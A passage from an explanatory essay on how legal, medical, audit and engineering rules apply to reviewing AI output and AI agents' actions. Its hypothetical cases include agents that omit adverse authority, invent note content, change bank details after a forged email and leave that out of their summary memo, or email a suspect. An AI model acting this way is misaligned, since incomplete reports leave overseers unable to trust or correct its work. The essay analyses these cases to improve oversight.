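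In all of these cases the error was visible in the filing. Anyone with a copy and access to a legal database could have found it, usually within minutes, by looking up the citation. The lawyers hadn't checked, so a duty to check the document was the right remedy. Such a duty doesn't need to mention AI. In August 2026 ComplexDiscovery reported two appellate rulings, one on systematically defective citations and the other on an apparently false quotation, in which neither court attributed the errors to AI.

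By October 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued at least 490 court filings with AI hallucinations in his public database, according to the Associated Press. He had put the rate of new cases at two or three a day. At two a day, the total would have passed 1,300 by December 2026, though this is an extrapolation.

The database is good evidence that lawyers file fabricated citations but poor evidence of where AI errors usually occur. Judges and opponents read what lawyers file, and they have the means and the incentive to look up citations. Nobody outside the firm sees its calendar or an agent's saved notes. If an agent enters a wrong date and the lawyer misses a deadline, the court will probably hear about the missed deadline but may never learn that AI was involved. Fabricated citations would therefore make up most of the reported cases even if agents made most of their errors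 elsewhere.

### Emails, deadlines and missing material

The law covers work outside the filed document mostly through older rules, which tend to require lawyers to have reasonable precautions in place rather than to check each item.

The ABA's model rule on confidentiality requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent inadvertent disclosure. If a privileged memo goes to the other side in a federal case, Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence can preserve the privilege, provided the disclosure was inadvertent and the client's side took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. The lawyer in the constructed case would want to show that the firm had restricted what the agent could attach or send.

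False statements in emails fall under a different model rule, which forbids a lawyer from *knowingly* making a false statement of material fact or law to someone outside the firm. A lawyer who never saw an AI agent's email will rarely have known that it was false, so she is unlikely to have broken this rule unless she ignored some warning. Her duty to supervise might still apply, because the ABA committee treated the model rule on supervising nonlawyer assistance as covering AI tools. That rule requires reasonable efforts to ensure that the assistance is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations.

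*Pincay v. Andrews* (2004) is a useful pre-AI precedent on deadlines. A lawyer missed the 30-day limit for an appeal because a paralegal had misread the rule and told him he had 60 days. The federal appeals court considered this a bad mistake but upheld the trial judge's decision to excuse it. The court refused to hold that delegating the calendar to a paralegal was automatically inexcusable, because modern law practice depends on delegating repetitive tasks. Courts have been less tolerant about citations. A July 2026 ruling held that a lawyer must check them and that a paralegal's check alone is not enough.

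It isn't clear which of these an agent's calendar entry resembles. A court might treat the agent like the paralegal in *Pincay* and ask whether the firm's system for deadlines was sensible. It might also treat a date calculated by AI like any other output, which SB 574 will require California lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify.

A duty to verify output is hardest to apply to material that the output leaves out. American lawyers do have some duties to be complete. Under federal Rule 26(g), a lawyer who signs a disclosure that a party must make without being asked certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it is "complete and correct". Lawyers must also tell the court about controlling authority that is directly against their client if the other side has not mentioned it, but the model rule limits this duty to authority "known to the lawyer".

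Suppose an agent's research turns up an adverse case and the agent leaves it out of the draft. The case is in the log of tool calls, which the lawyer has not read. She does not have actual knowledge of it, so she has probably not broken the rule on adverse authority, although a competent researcher might have found the case anyway. If a human associate had found the case and left it out, she could at least have asked him whether anything unhelpful had come up.

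## Medicine: reviewing the basis of a recommendation

Under US medical-device law, a maker can keep software that advises doctors outside device regulation only if, among other things, doctors can examine the basis for a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. A partner checks something similar when asking an associate whether the research behind a draft turned up anything unhelpful.

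Reviewing the basis of a recommendation requires the professional to see more than the recommendation itself. But the basis doesn't show what else the program did. A doctor might see exactly why a program recommended a drug and still not know that it had also written to the pharmacy.

### The federal test for decision-support software

The test is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

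1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional. (Software that advises patients fails.)
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

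In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets the criteria. The FDA issued this non-binding guidance on 29 January, replacing a version from 23 days earlier. Under the fourth criterion, the agency recommends telling the doctor what data the software needs, how its makers developed and validated it, and what is known and unknown about the particular patient.

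One of the guidance's examples is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure. It lists the practice guidelines it applies, describes how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the medical record. The lawyers' rules barely address the problem of hidden gaps. This last feature reveals one kind of gap, but only for information the software was designed to look for.

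The doctor also needs time to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions meets the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have that time. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. A program that estimates someone's future risk of heart trouble may therefore escape regulation, while one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours still counts as a device. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated urgency under the third criterion. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), considers the overall approach unchanged and notes that the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

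The fourth criterion applies to the product, so a doctor who never reviews the basis of a recommendation does not breach it. Any duty to review it comes from the standard of care or a medical board's rules.

Language models also make it less clear what the "basis" is. A program that applies a guideline can display the rule it used, but a language model can produce a convincing rationale that has little to do with how it arrived at the recommendation. This may matter less than it seems, because a doctor who opens the guideline and finds that it supports the treatment has a good reason to prescribe it, whatever happened inside the model. The rationale is less useful for finding out what the model ignored. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

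The test also assumes that software recommends and a person then decides. An agent that orders a drug on its own would probably fail the third criterion because it replaces the doctor's judgment. The same agent might also send bills and book appointments, which a separate exclusion in the statute covers. One product could therefore be a regulated device for some of its actions and not for others.

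### Texas and California

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, lets a practitioner use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on treatment, if the practitioner "reviews all records created with artificial intelligence". The review must be consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The practitioner must also tell patients that AI is being used. Civil penalties are up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and up to $25,000 for a knowing one.

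The version originally introduced in the Texas Legislature covered AI used for "diagnostic or other purposes" and required practitioners to check all information from the AI process for accuracy before entering it in the patient's record. The enacted section does not itself say when the review must happen. It also drops "or other purposes", so an AI tool that only writes up a visit may fall outside it. If the tool also suggests a diagnosis, the duty extends to "all records", which could include records the doctor would not normally open.

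California's AB 3030, reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), applies when a clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a written or spoken communication to a patient about the patient's health. The communication must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" it. California legislators later removed nearly the same words from the citation rule for lawyers.

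A clinic can comply with AB 3030 by either reviewing a message or labelling it. If an agent sent a wrong test result that no human had seen, the clinic would still comply as long as the message carried the disclaimer, which would at least alert the patient to be cautious. The law does not cover appointment scheduling, billing or other clerical matters, although a wrong appointment date can delay treatment.

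| What an agent leaves behind | Texas SB 1188 (diagnostic uses) | California AB 3030 |
|---|---|---|
| Note in the patient's record | Review | Not covered |
| Message to a patient about a test result | Review, if it counts as a record | Disclaimer, or a licensed provider reads and reviews it |
| Referral letter to another doctor | Review, if it counts as a record | Not covered |
| Appointment reminder | Probably not covered | Not covered |
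| Query to an outside service | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The Texas column depends on what counts as a record, which the AI section does not define.

Another California bill, AB 1979, would require health facilities and doctors' offices to ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the output of a decision-support system, according to the summary of its April 2026 text in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). "Clinical decision" there includes educating patients, handing a patient over to another professional, and other documentation that takes professional expertise, so the bill would cover several activities that AB 3030 leaves out. The board's staff called the goal laudable but recommended no position.

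### Medical boards and associations

Medical boards have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The Medical Board of California says that doctors may use AI as a tool if their care meets the usual standard. According to Law360, the 2024 guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) holds the doctor responsible even if a hospital supplied the AI. This is demanding because the hospital usually chooses the settings and decides how long to keep the logs.

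The North Carolina Medical Board's *Documentation* (2018, amended January 2026) calls an "accurate, current, and complete" record an essential part of care. For notes made with AI, it tells doctors to ensure that the transcription is accurate. It does not repeat "complete" there, although the general standard still applies.

In June the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, resolved to seek laws requiring AI tools to work under the treating physician's direction and to have auditable data on safety and efficacy, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). More detailed rules may follow, since the FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards. A review of public minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic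 boards, reported in BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), found that only 24 had put AI on the agenda since 2023.

### The AI scribe

An AI scribe records a visit, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign. About 30% of US doctors use one, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article.

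Suppose a patient with an irregular heartbeat mentions during a visit that she stopped taking her blood thinner two weeks ago because of nosebleeds. The scribe's draft leaves this out and says she denies feeling dizzy, although nobody asked her. The doctor reads the draft that evening, after seeing twenty other patients.

The doctor can see the invented sentence in the draft and may question whether she asked about dizziness, though she may need a good memory to be sure. Some inventions are easier to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a Dutch-speaking clinic, describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", or plant care. But nothing in the draft prompts her to think about the blood thinner. Unless she remembers the remark, she can find the omission only by checking the recording or transcript.

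She also cannot treat every difference between the transcript and the note as an error, because a note is supposed to be shorter than the conversation. A program that listed every sentence missing from the note would list mostly small talk. *For the record*, a review of the technology, observes that deciding what a note can safely leave out takes clinical judgment.

The recording may not be kept for long. UCLA Health keeps scribe audio and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft keeps files from its scribe for up to 90 days, according to the Oman Observer. UCSF Health tells patients that it permanently deletes recordings within 30 days. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog's account of a New England Journal of Medicine article, reports that most US institutions delete the transcript once the note is final, mainly because they fear it could be used against them in malpractice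 suits. Many institutions never receive the audio.

Deletion also protects privacy, since few patients would want a hospital to keep every conversation indefinitely. But if the patient has a stroke three months later, nobody can tell whether she mentioned the blood thinner, and anyone reading the signed note would infer that she did not. Lawyers disagree about how much to keep. Clyde & Co suggested that defendants may need audit trails, but a lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* warned that keeping too much also creates litigation risk. His colleague would keep system logs, but in technical files separate from the clinical note.

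Even an intact sound recording doesn't let a reviewer check everything. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 simulated medication histories containing 2,160 items of information. The scribe omitted 10 items with video and 358 with sound alone. People hold up a pill bottle without reading the label aloud, so a reviewer with only the audio would miss much of what the scribe missed.

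### How often scribes invent and omit

The most detailed count comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used GPT-4 in 18 different set-ups to write 450 notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

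Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained inventions. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) were clinically relevant and missing from the note. The percentages are not directly comparable because the first is a share of what the model wrote and the second is a share of what people said. The notes averaged about 0.4 inventions and 3.8 omissions each.

The researchers classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They found that 44% of the inventions were major but only 16.7% of the omissions, and concluded that inventions are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major inventions 286 to 84. A doctor who caught every invention but no omissions would have missed more than three quarters of the major errors.

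These error rates come from a team's tests of its own company's prompts, not from a product in use. Some of the prompts did much worse than others, and the model is now several generations old. One revised series of prompts cut major omissions from 61 to zero across 25 notes, so better design can greatly reduce such errors.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied real visits at the University of California, Davis. In the summer of 2024, 31 doctors used a commercial AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of the rated notes and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3% of notes they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a wrong drug dose or a missing CT scan.

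The doctors judged the draft notes of their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, without comparing them to a recording, so they would have missed any omitted detail that they had forgotten themselves. In their ratings, serious omissions (7 notes) were slightly rarer than serious inventions (9 notes), the reverse of what Asgari and colleagues found with a transcript. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that memory caused this, but it is the pattern one would expect if doctors checking from memory overlook omissions.

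It is less clear whether AI scribes do worse than doctors. In a Veterans Health Administration study, described in the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits. Blinded raters scored the human notes higher in every case, by as much as 23 points out of 50 according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The recordings were partly a stress test, since NEJM Clinician reports that two included accented speech, one had background noise and in one the speakers wore masks.

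*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* suggests the opposite. Its researchers compared 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient clinic, with one note in each pair by a clinician and the other by a scribe. The scribe's notes averaged 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, which included freedom from omissions, against 3.94 for the clinicians'. The scribe's notes were slightly less accurate, at 4.67 against 4.83. The sample is small, and the result may be compatible with that of the Veterans study. The clinicians in that study worked from a recording, while a doctor in a busy clinic may have to write from memory and leave things out. If so, a scribe could reduce total omissions and still leave some that its user has no way to notice.

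### When the scribe also acts

These studies measured notes, but an agent connected to the hospital's record system could go on to draft a prescription renewal, choose a billing code and write to the patient. In the invented case, it might queue a renewal of the blood thinner and message the patient to tell her to continue her usual medicines.

If the doctor does remember the nosebleeds and corrects the note, the renewal and the message will still reflect the earlier draft unless the software links them to the note. Without that link, the record would contain an accurate note and a prescription that contradicts it.

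The renewal would normally wait for the doctor's signature, so she would see it, but an order shows only a drug and a dose, not whether the patient still takes it. Reviewing the basis could help here. If the order included a note that the patient was taking the blood thinner "according to the medication list of 3 March", the doctor could see that it was based on old information without having to search the transcript for what was missing.

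Billing codes pose a different problem because the note they are based on may be wrong. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a guide to scribes, warns of plausible details that nobody "obtained, observed, or performed" during the visit. If a scribe invents a physical examination and an agent bases the billing code on the note, the clinic may charge for work that nobody did. Comparing the code with the note would not reveal the error, because the two would match.

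Besides the draft, the vendor may hold an audio recording of the visit, a transcript and metadata, according to Physicians Practice (2026). A doctor can check the draft and sign the note without opening any of these, and an error can remain in the transcript after she corrects the note.

### Tests that no clinician reads

Some medical AI can be used without a clinician reviewing its output. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A staff member at an ordinary clinic takes the photographs, and the software returns either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the test in a year. No clinician has to interpret the images. In the trial that supported the authorisation, which enrolled 900 patients, the software correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and about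 90% of those without it.

Because the software analyses images, it fails the first of the four criteria and is a device, however well its results are explained. The maker had to give the regulator evidence of its accuracy before selling it, and that evidence takes the place of a doctor's review of each result. The clinic still has to choose suitable patients and make sure those who need a specialist see one.

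Responsibility for a wrong reading shifts toward the maker. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis and must accept it, and the maker of IDx-DR has said it accepts this liability. Legislators have considered shifting some responsibility even when a clinician is involved. AB 2575, a 2026 California bill, would stop developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that a health worker failed to override the output. Without such a rule, a maker can blame a reviewer who had little chance of noticing the error.

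The eye test is a favourable case because it takes one kind of input and returns one of a few results, so a trial can cover most of what it does. Even so, a specialist looking at the same photograph might notice signs of glaucoma, which the software is not designed to report. An agent that writes notes, queues orders and answers messages can take many more actions, so a trial could cover far less of what it does.

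## Accounting: evidence that nothing is missing

A doctor checking an AI scribe's note can reliably find an omission only by starting from the recording and working towards the note. Auditors have turned this into a general method. They check accounts prepared by someone else, who may have reasons to leave things out, such as a debt that would alarm a lender. Auditing standards therefore distinguish completeness, which means that everything that should be included is there, from accuracy, and they explain which tests can establish completeness.

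### Which end to start from

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, lists several kinds of claim that a company makes when it presents its accounts. Existence means that the assets and debts are real and that the recorded transactions took place. Completeness means that the accounts include every transaction that belongs in them. Accuracy, which falls mostly under "valuation" in the standard, means that the amounts are right.

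Suppose a wholesaler makes four sales in a week and records them badly.

| Sale | Goods delivered | Invoice | Ledger entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £400 | £400 | £400 |
| B | £250 | £250 | £250 |
| C | £600 | None | None |
| D | None | None | £240 |
| E | £150 | £150 | £510 |

The ledger has four entries for four deliveries, and both columns add up to £1,400 because the three errors happen to cancel out.

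An auditor can start from the ledger and look for the invoice behind each entry, which is called vouching. She will find that sale D has no invoice and that the entry for sale E is £360 too high, but she will not find sale C, because it has no ledger entry. If she starts from the delivery records and looks for each one in the ledger, which is called tracing, she will find that sale C is missing. But she will miss sale D, because the goods never left the warehouse and so there is no delivery record.

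The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a serious error, because the procedure may be the wrong one for finding it. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts they owe according to the ledger will not reveal debts that the company never recorded. To find omitted items, the auditor has to choose from a source that includes them, and the number of items chosen matters only once the source is right. That source could be shipping documents for unrecorded sales, or payments made after year-end for unrecorded debts the company owes, since some of those payments will be for goods received before year-end.

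Tracing can also miss sales, because the delivery records may themselves be incomplete. If a driver takes goods out of the back door without any paperwork, neither test will find the sale, though a stock count might. A completeness test is only as reliable as the list it starts from, which should preferably come from someone who had no part in preparing the ledger.

### Testing an agent's memo in both directions

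The accountant whose agent sorted out a supplier's account received a one-page memo. Suppose the memo lists two actions by the agent, a message to the supplier and a correction to one ledger entry. The accountant finds the message in the sent-mail folder and the correction in the ledger. This check is called vouching, and it establishes that the actions in the memo took place.

Now suppose the agent also changed the supplier's bank details after reading a forged email, and the memo does not mention the change. The accountant cannot find it by reading the memo, however carefully. The accountant has to start from the accounting system's own history of changes and look for each one in the memo. Otherwise, the next payment will go to a fraudster.

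Vouching is still worth doing, and professionals sometimes skip even that. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that had cost about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The errors were visible on the page, and an outside academic noticed them. Anyone who checked the footnotes against a library catalogue could have caught them before the report went out.

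Tracing can be much less work than reading everything the agent did. In the constructed case, the lawyer could have started from the sent-mail folder, the calendar and the history of the shared files. She would then have had six items to check besides the brief, instead of 214 tool calls, and both errors were among the six. But she would have needed to know which systems the agent could reach, and she would have missed the query to an outside service, which might leave no entry in the firm's own systems.

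The same method finds work that the agent did not do. If a company asks an agent to reconcile its accounts with all 80 of its suppliers, the agent may return 76 perfect reconciliations. A reviewer who checks only those 76 will find nothing wrong. Starting from the list of suppliers quickly shows that four are missing.

The comparison with auditing is limited because an AI agent's actions have no common unit of size. Auditors can tolerate many small omissions because they look for errors large enough to matter to someone who reads the accounts, and they can usually measure size in money. One short email from an agent can do more damage than a hundred wrong entries. A lawyer or doctor who used the auditor's method would still have to decide which actions are too minor to trace.

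### Evidence and supervision

Under AS 1105, auditors must obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence for their opinion. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness to its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. More evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality. Relevance depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to find amounts that are too high or too low, so the direction of a test is part of the duty. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company or the auditor obtains it directly. Asking the company's staff is not enough on its own.

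An agent report, the agent's own summary of what it did, would rank low on this scale because reading it is much like asking a member of staff. The rule about staff concerns the company under audit, so it does not strictly cover the auditor's own software, but the reason for it applies to both.

When auditors use information that the company produced, such as a list of unpaid invoices, they must test its accuracy and completeness or test the controls over them. This duty applies as written if the company's AI agent compiled the list. If the company passes on electronic information from outside, such as bank records, auditors must also understand how the company received and processed it, and then test either whether the company altered it or whether the controls over it work. The PCAOB added this second requirement in amendments published in the Federal Register (2024), and it would matter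 if a company's agent collected and reformatted those records.

Testing controls is useful where nobody could retest every item. An auditor might check whether the accounting system blocks a change to the bank details until a second person approves it. If it does, and nobody can switch the safeguard off unnoticed, the auditor has some assurance about all such changes, including those that no memo mentions.

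The rule is good, but auditors do not always follow it. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) found that 17% of the deficiencies inspectors identified in the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles involved insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of data, or of the controls over it. The data were mostly ordinary company reports, which are much easier to test than the work of an AI agent.

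The duties to supervise and review are less advanced. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, the engagement partner, who has primary responsibility for an audit, must make sure team members know what to do and raise significant problems. The partner, or someone helping the partner, must review whether each member did and documented the work, whether it achieved its objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. The supervision needed depends on the company, the task, the risk of error, and each person's knowledge and skill.

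The PCAOB wrote this standard for teams of people. An AI agent is not a team member in that sense, so the partner supervises the person who runs it. The partner also reviews the work mainly through documentation, and can establish from the file that the documented work took place, but not that all the work is in the file. This gap is tolerable with people because a junior who has emailed the client will usually mention it, and each team member has a duty to speak up about significant concerns. An agent could send the same email without anyone on the team knowing there was something to document.

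The international standards, which many other countries use in some form, impose similar duties. ISA 500 covers evidence, including the accuracy and completeness of a company's information. ISA 220 makes the engagement partner responsible for directing, supervising and reviewing the work, and expressly treats technology as one of the resources the partner must manage. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), which issues the Australian versions, requires auditors to design a sample around the purpose of the test and the characteristics of the items they are choosing from, a more general form of the rule about direction.

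### The UK regulator's guidance on agents

On 30 March 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published guidance on generative and agentic AI. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), no other audit regulator had done so. The FRC was not responding to quality problems it had found. The guidance is for the central teams that build AI tools at audit firms, but responsibility remains with firms and individual auditors.

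The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to audit quality into deficient outputs, misused outputs and non-compliant methods. Omissions are one of five kinds of deficiency it lists in language model output, along with hallucinations, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. In an agentic system, the model that coordinates the work may also leave out part of the goal at the start, or attribute to another component a conclusion that component never produced. Its version of the goal may also drift as the system repeatedly compresses the original instructions to save space.

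A person can misuse a sound output by assuming that it is complete. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts and never looks for other obligations that the company should have set money aside for.

A method can fail to comply with auditing standards even when the tool works and people use it as instructed. For instance, an AI tool may examine all of a company's contracts rather than a sample, but provide weaker evidence about each one than an auditor would. A firm that overestimates the strength of that evidence may end up with too little to support its opinion.

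Firms can reduce these risks through the design of the tool, testing before release (which the FRC calls certification), training and policies, and human checks. How they combine these is a matter of judgment. The FRC accepts that less review may be appropriate if a tool does consistently well in testing. It also allows for a tool that makes more mistakes, if the procedure as a whole leaves less risk of a wrong audit opinion than the alternatives.

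The two human checks are review and oversight. Reviewers check whether the final output is complete, accurate, consistent and suitable for its purpose. They may need to form an independent view first, for example by listing the risks in a company's accounts before comparing that list with the tool's. Oversight takes place while an agent is running, at control points the firm chooses. The agent might stop when an intermediate result is ready, when it is about to take a certain kind of action, or after a set amount of time or activity. A person then decides whether and how it continues.

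Control points suit agents better than most of the rules for lawyers and doctors do, because a person can step in before the agent sends an email. But they protect only against problems the designers anticipated, and they depend on that person's judgment. The FRC notes that this judgment can fail if the auditor does not understand the task or shows automation bias.

A firm can also have one model check another. A second model may have different strengths and biases, and the FRC thinks that even the same model can usefully review its own output if the prompt gives it different priorities. Depending on the result, the system can revise the work, reject it or pass it to a person. Or the firm can have several models attempt the task and then choose or combine the best answers. These checks are inexpensive and probably catch many errors, but the direction of the test still matters. A model that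 receives only a summary is no better placed to find an omission than a person would be, so it needs the original documents too.

### Two worked examples

Both of the FRC's worked examples concern an imaginary firm. In the first, a tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings so that the auditor can focus on the most relevant parts. The tool divides the minutes into numbered segments, summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes that no single meeting would reveal, and merges the results. Its instructions are to include a matter if in doubt and to cite the segment behind each statement.

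The citations make vouching easy because the auditor can trace any sentence to its source. They don't show what the summary left out, so the firm also requires the auditor to read the minutes and check that the summary is complete and accurate. The firm considered whether a more complex system might make it safe to skip this step, but was not confident that current models could be consistent enough. The requirement is sensible, but it means the auditor still reads everything, and the tool saves time mainly by showing where to read closely.

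In the second example, a tool chooses which contracts the auditor should test for errors in recorded revenue. It searches each contract for signs of risk. Some are unambiguous, such as the word "refund" or an unusually long contract term. Others, such as whether the seller's obligations are distinct from one another, need evaluation, and the tool uses a separate prompt for each. A calculator turns the results into a score, and every contract above a threshold goes into the sample.

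Here nobody checks each contract's classification. The auditor reviews whether the result fits their understanding of the company, and the tool can refer uncertain cases to a person. Otherwise the firm relies on pre-release tests of the tool on contracts from different sectors, including some deliberately ambiguous ones. It treats performance in those tests as a good proxy for performance in use.

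Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts and 50 of them are high-risk. The tool selects 60, including 40 of the 50. The auditor examines the 60 and finds that 20 are false alarms. The ten that the tool missed are among the 940 that nobody opens. The FRC expects the auditor to stay alert, while testing the selected contracts, for signs of trouble in the rest. That helps somewhat, but opening some of the 940 would be a more direct check, although a random 100 of them would contain only about one of the missed contracts on average.

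Neither the tool nor the auditor would detect a contract that the company never uploaded. To find one, the auditor would have to start from something else, such as customer payments, and check whether each has a matching contract.

### What the guidance leaves out

The agent in the second example follows a path that people designed from start to finish, and it does not write to anyone or change any records. The FRC lists connections to email, record and transaction systems among an agent's possible components, but the risk it identifies if they fail is deficient output. An agent could email a finance director, reveal that the auditors suspect him of fraud, and still produce a flawless final working paper. A firm could prevent this with the FRC's control points, or with rules on what the agent may do without permission, but the examples don't show how. The FRC also deliberately leaves out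 cybersecurity, including the risk of putting a client's data into cloud-based AI tools.

Practitioners have raised other objections. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph". The guidance mentions the bias in several places, but Clark has a point, because it suggests teaching staff strategies to avoid the bias without naming any. He also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, since most AI in audit arrives as new features in products that firms already use. Ian Pay, who leads the institute's data analytics and technology work, noted that smaller firms lack the specialist teams that the guidance assumes. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the accounting firm RSM UK, a member of the working group that contributed to the guidance,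 had heard that some readers found it dense.

The guidance also relies heavily on firms testing and monitoring their own tools. In 2025, the FRC had reviewed how the six largest UK firms approve automated tools and found that the firms generally did not measure the tools' effect on audit quality. A firm that does not measure this has a weak basis for deciding that its staff can review less.

The FRC used an AI tool to produce the web version of its guidance. A notice at the top of the page warns that no human verified the conversion and that it may contain errors or omissions. The FRC refers readers to the original PDF for the official text. It labelled the web version instead of reviewing it, much as a Californian clinic might do with a message.

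### The American position at the end of 2026

The PCAOB has no standard specific to AI and is not drafting one. As of November 2026, its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page lists current projects on fraud, going concern (whether a company can stay in business) and other subjects, some of which may touch on technology. AI comes under a research project on data and technology. Staff also plan guidance on "super intelligence", apparently the agency's current term for AI. It would cover use by companies in their financial reporting and by auditors, but the page gives no date for it.

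The board got new leadership in February and then invited comments on its priorities. Dozens of letters put AI at or near the top of the list, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but to do only part of an auditor's job, according to Hood's *PCAOB's Logothetis* (2026).

QC 1000, a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work, takes effect on 15 December 2026, after the Securities and Exchange Commission approved final amendments in November. A firm's quality control system would naturally include its process for approving and monitoring AI tools. Until the staff guidance appears, though, American auditors have to work out for themselves how the rules on evidence and supervision apply to an AI agent.

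The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), whose standards cover audits of US private companies, has moved a little faster. In October it issued a practice aid on how companies and auditors use AI, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026). The aid advises auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, including indirectly through other parts of the business. Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the institute's standards board is also considering guidance on generative and agentic AI.

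### Tools in the ethics code and in tax work

Most accountants are not auditors, and broader rules cover their work. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants revised its code in 2023 to deal with technology, and most of the changes took effect in December 2024. An accountant who intends to use the output of technology must determine whether that use is appropriate for its purpose. The factors to consider include what the technology does, how much the accountant will rely on it, whether the accountant can understand the output, and whether the inputs are suitable. The code also lists automation bias as a threat to good judgment.

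This duty requires accountants to think before relying on something, but it does not dictate a particular check. It works well when there is an output to rely on. If an accountant's AI agent writes to a client's bank, the accountant may never rely on the message, so the question of whether it is fit for use does not come up in the same way. The code's general principles of competence, due care and confidentiality still apply.

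In the United States, the AICPA's tax standards have included a section on reliance on tools since January 2024. Under this section, tax practitioners may rely on tools such as preparation software, but they must use professional judgment and care, and they remain responsible for the work. For a conventional program that fills in a return, a practitioner can meet this duty by understanding what the program does and reviewing the return before filing it. An AI agent with access to a client's tax account might also request an extension or answer a letter from the tax authority. Those actions would not appear on the return, so the practitioner would have to look for them in the tax authority's record of the account.

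## Engineering: control of the work and of the tools

In the United States, an engineer may generally seal a design only after being in responsible charge of it, which means controlling the work while it is under way, not just inspecting the finished drawings. An engineer who let a program produce a set of building plans and then reviewed them might therefore break the rules, even if the review was excellent. A tax practitioner, by contrast, can let a program fill in a return and take responsibility for it by reviewing the result.

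Engineers who build aircraft and cars also have rules about their tools. Before they can use a tool's results without checking each one, they must show that the tool is reliable enough, a process called tool qualification. Under both rules, some of the checking happens before the product is finished, which is also when an AI agent does most of what its user never sees.

### Responsible charge

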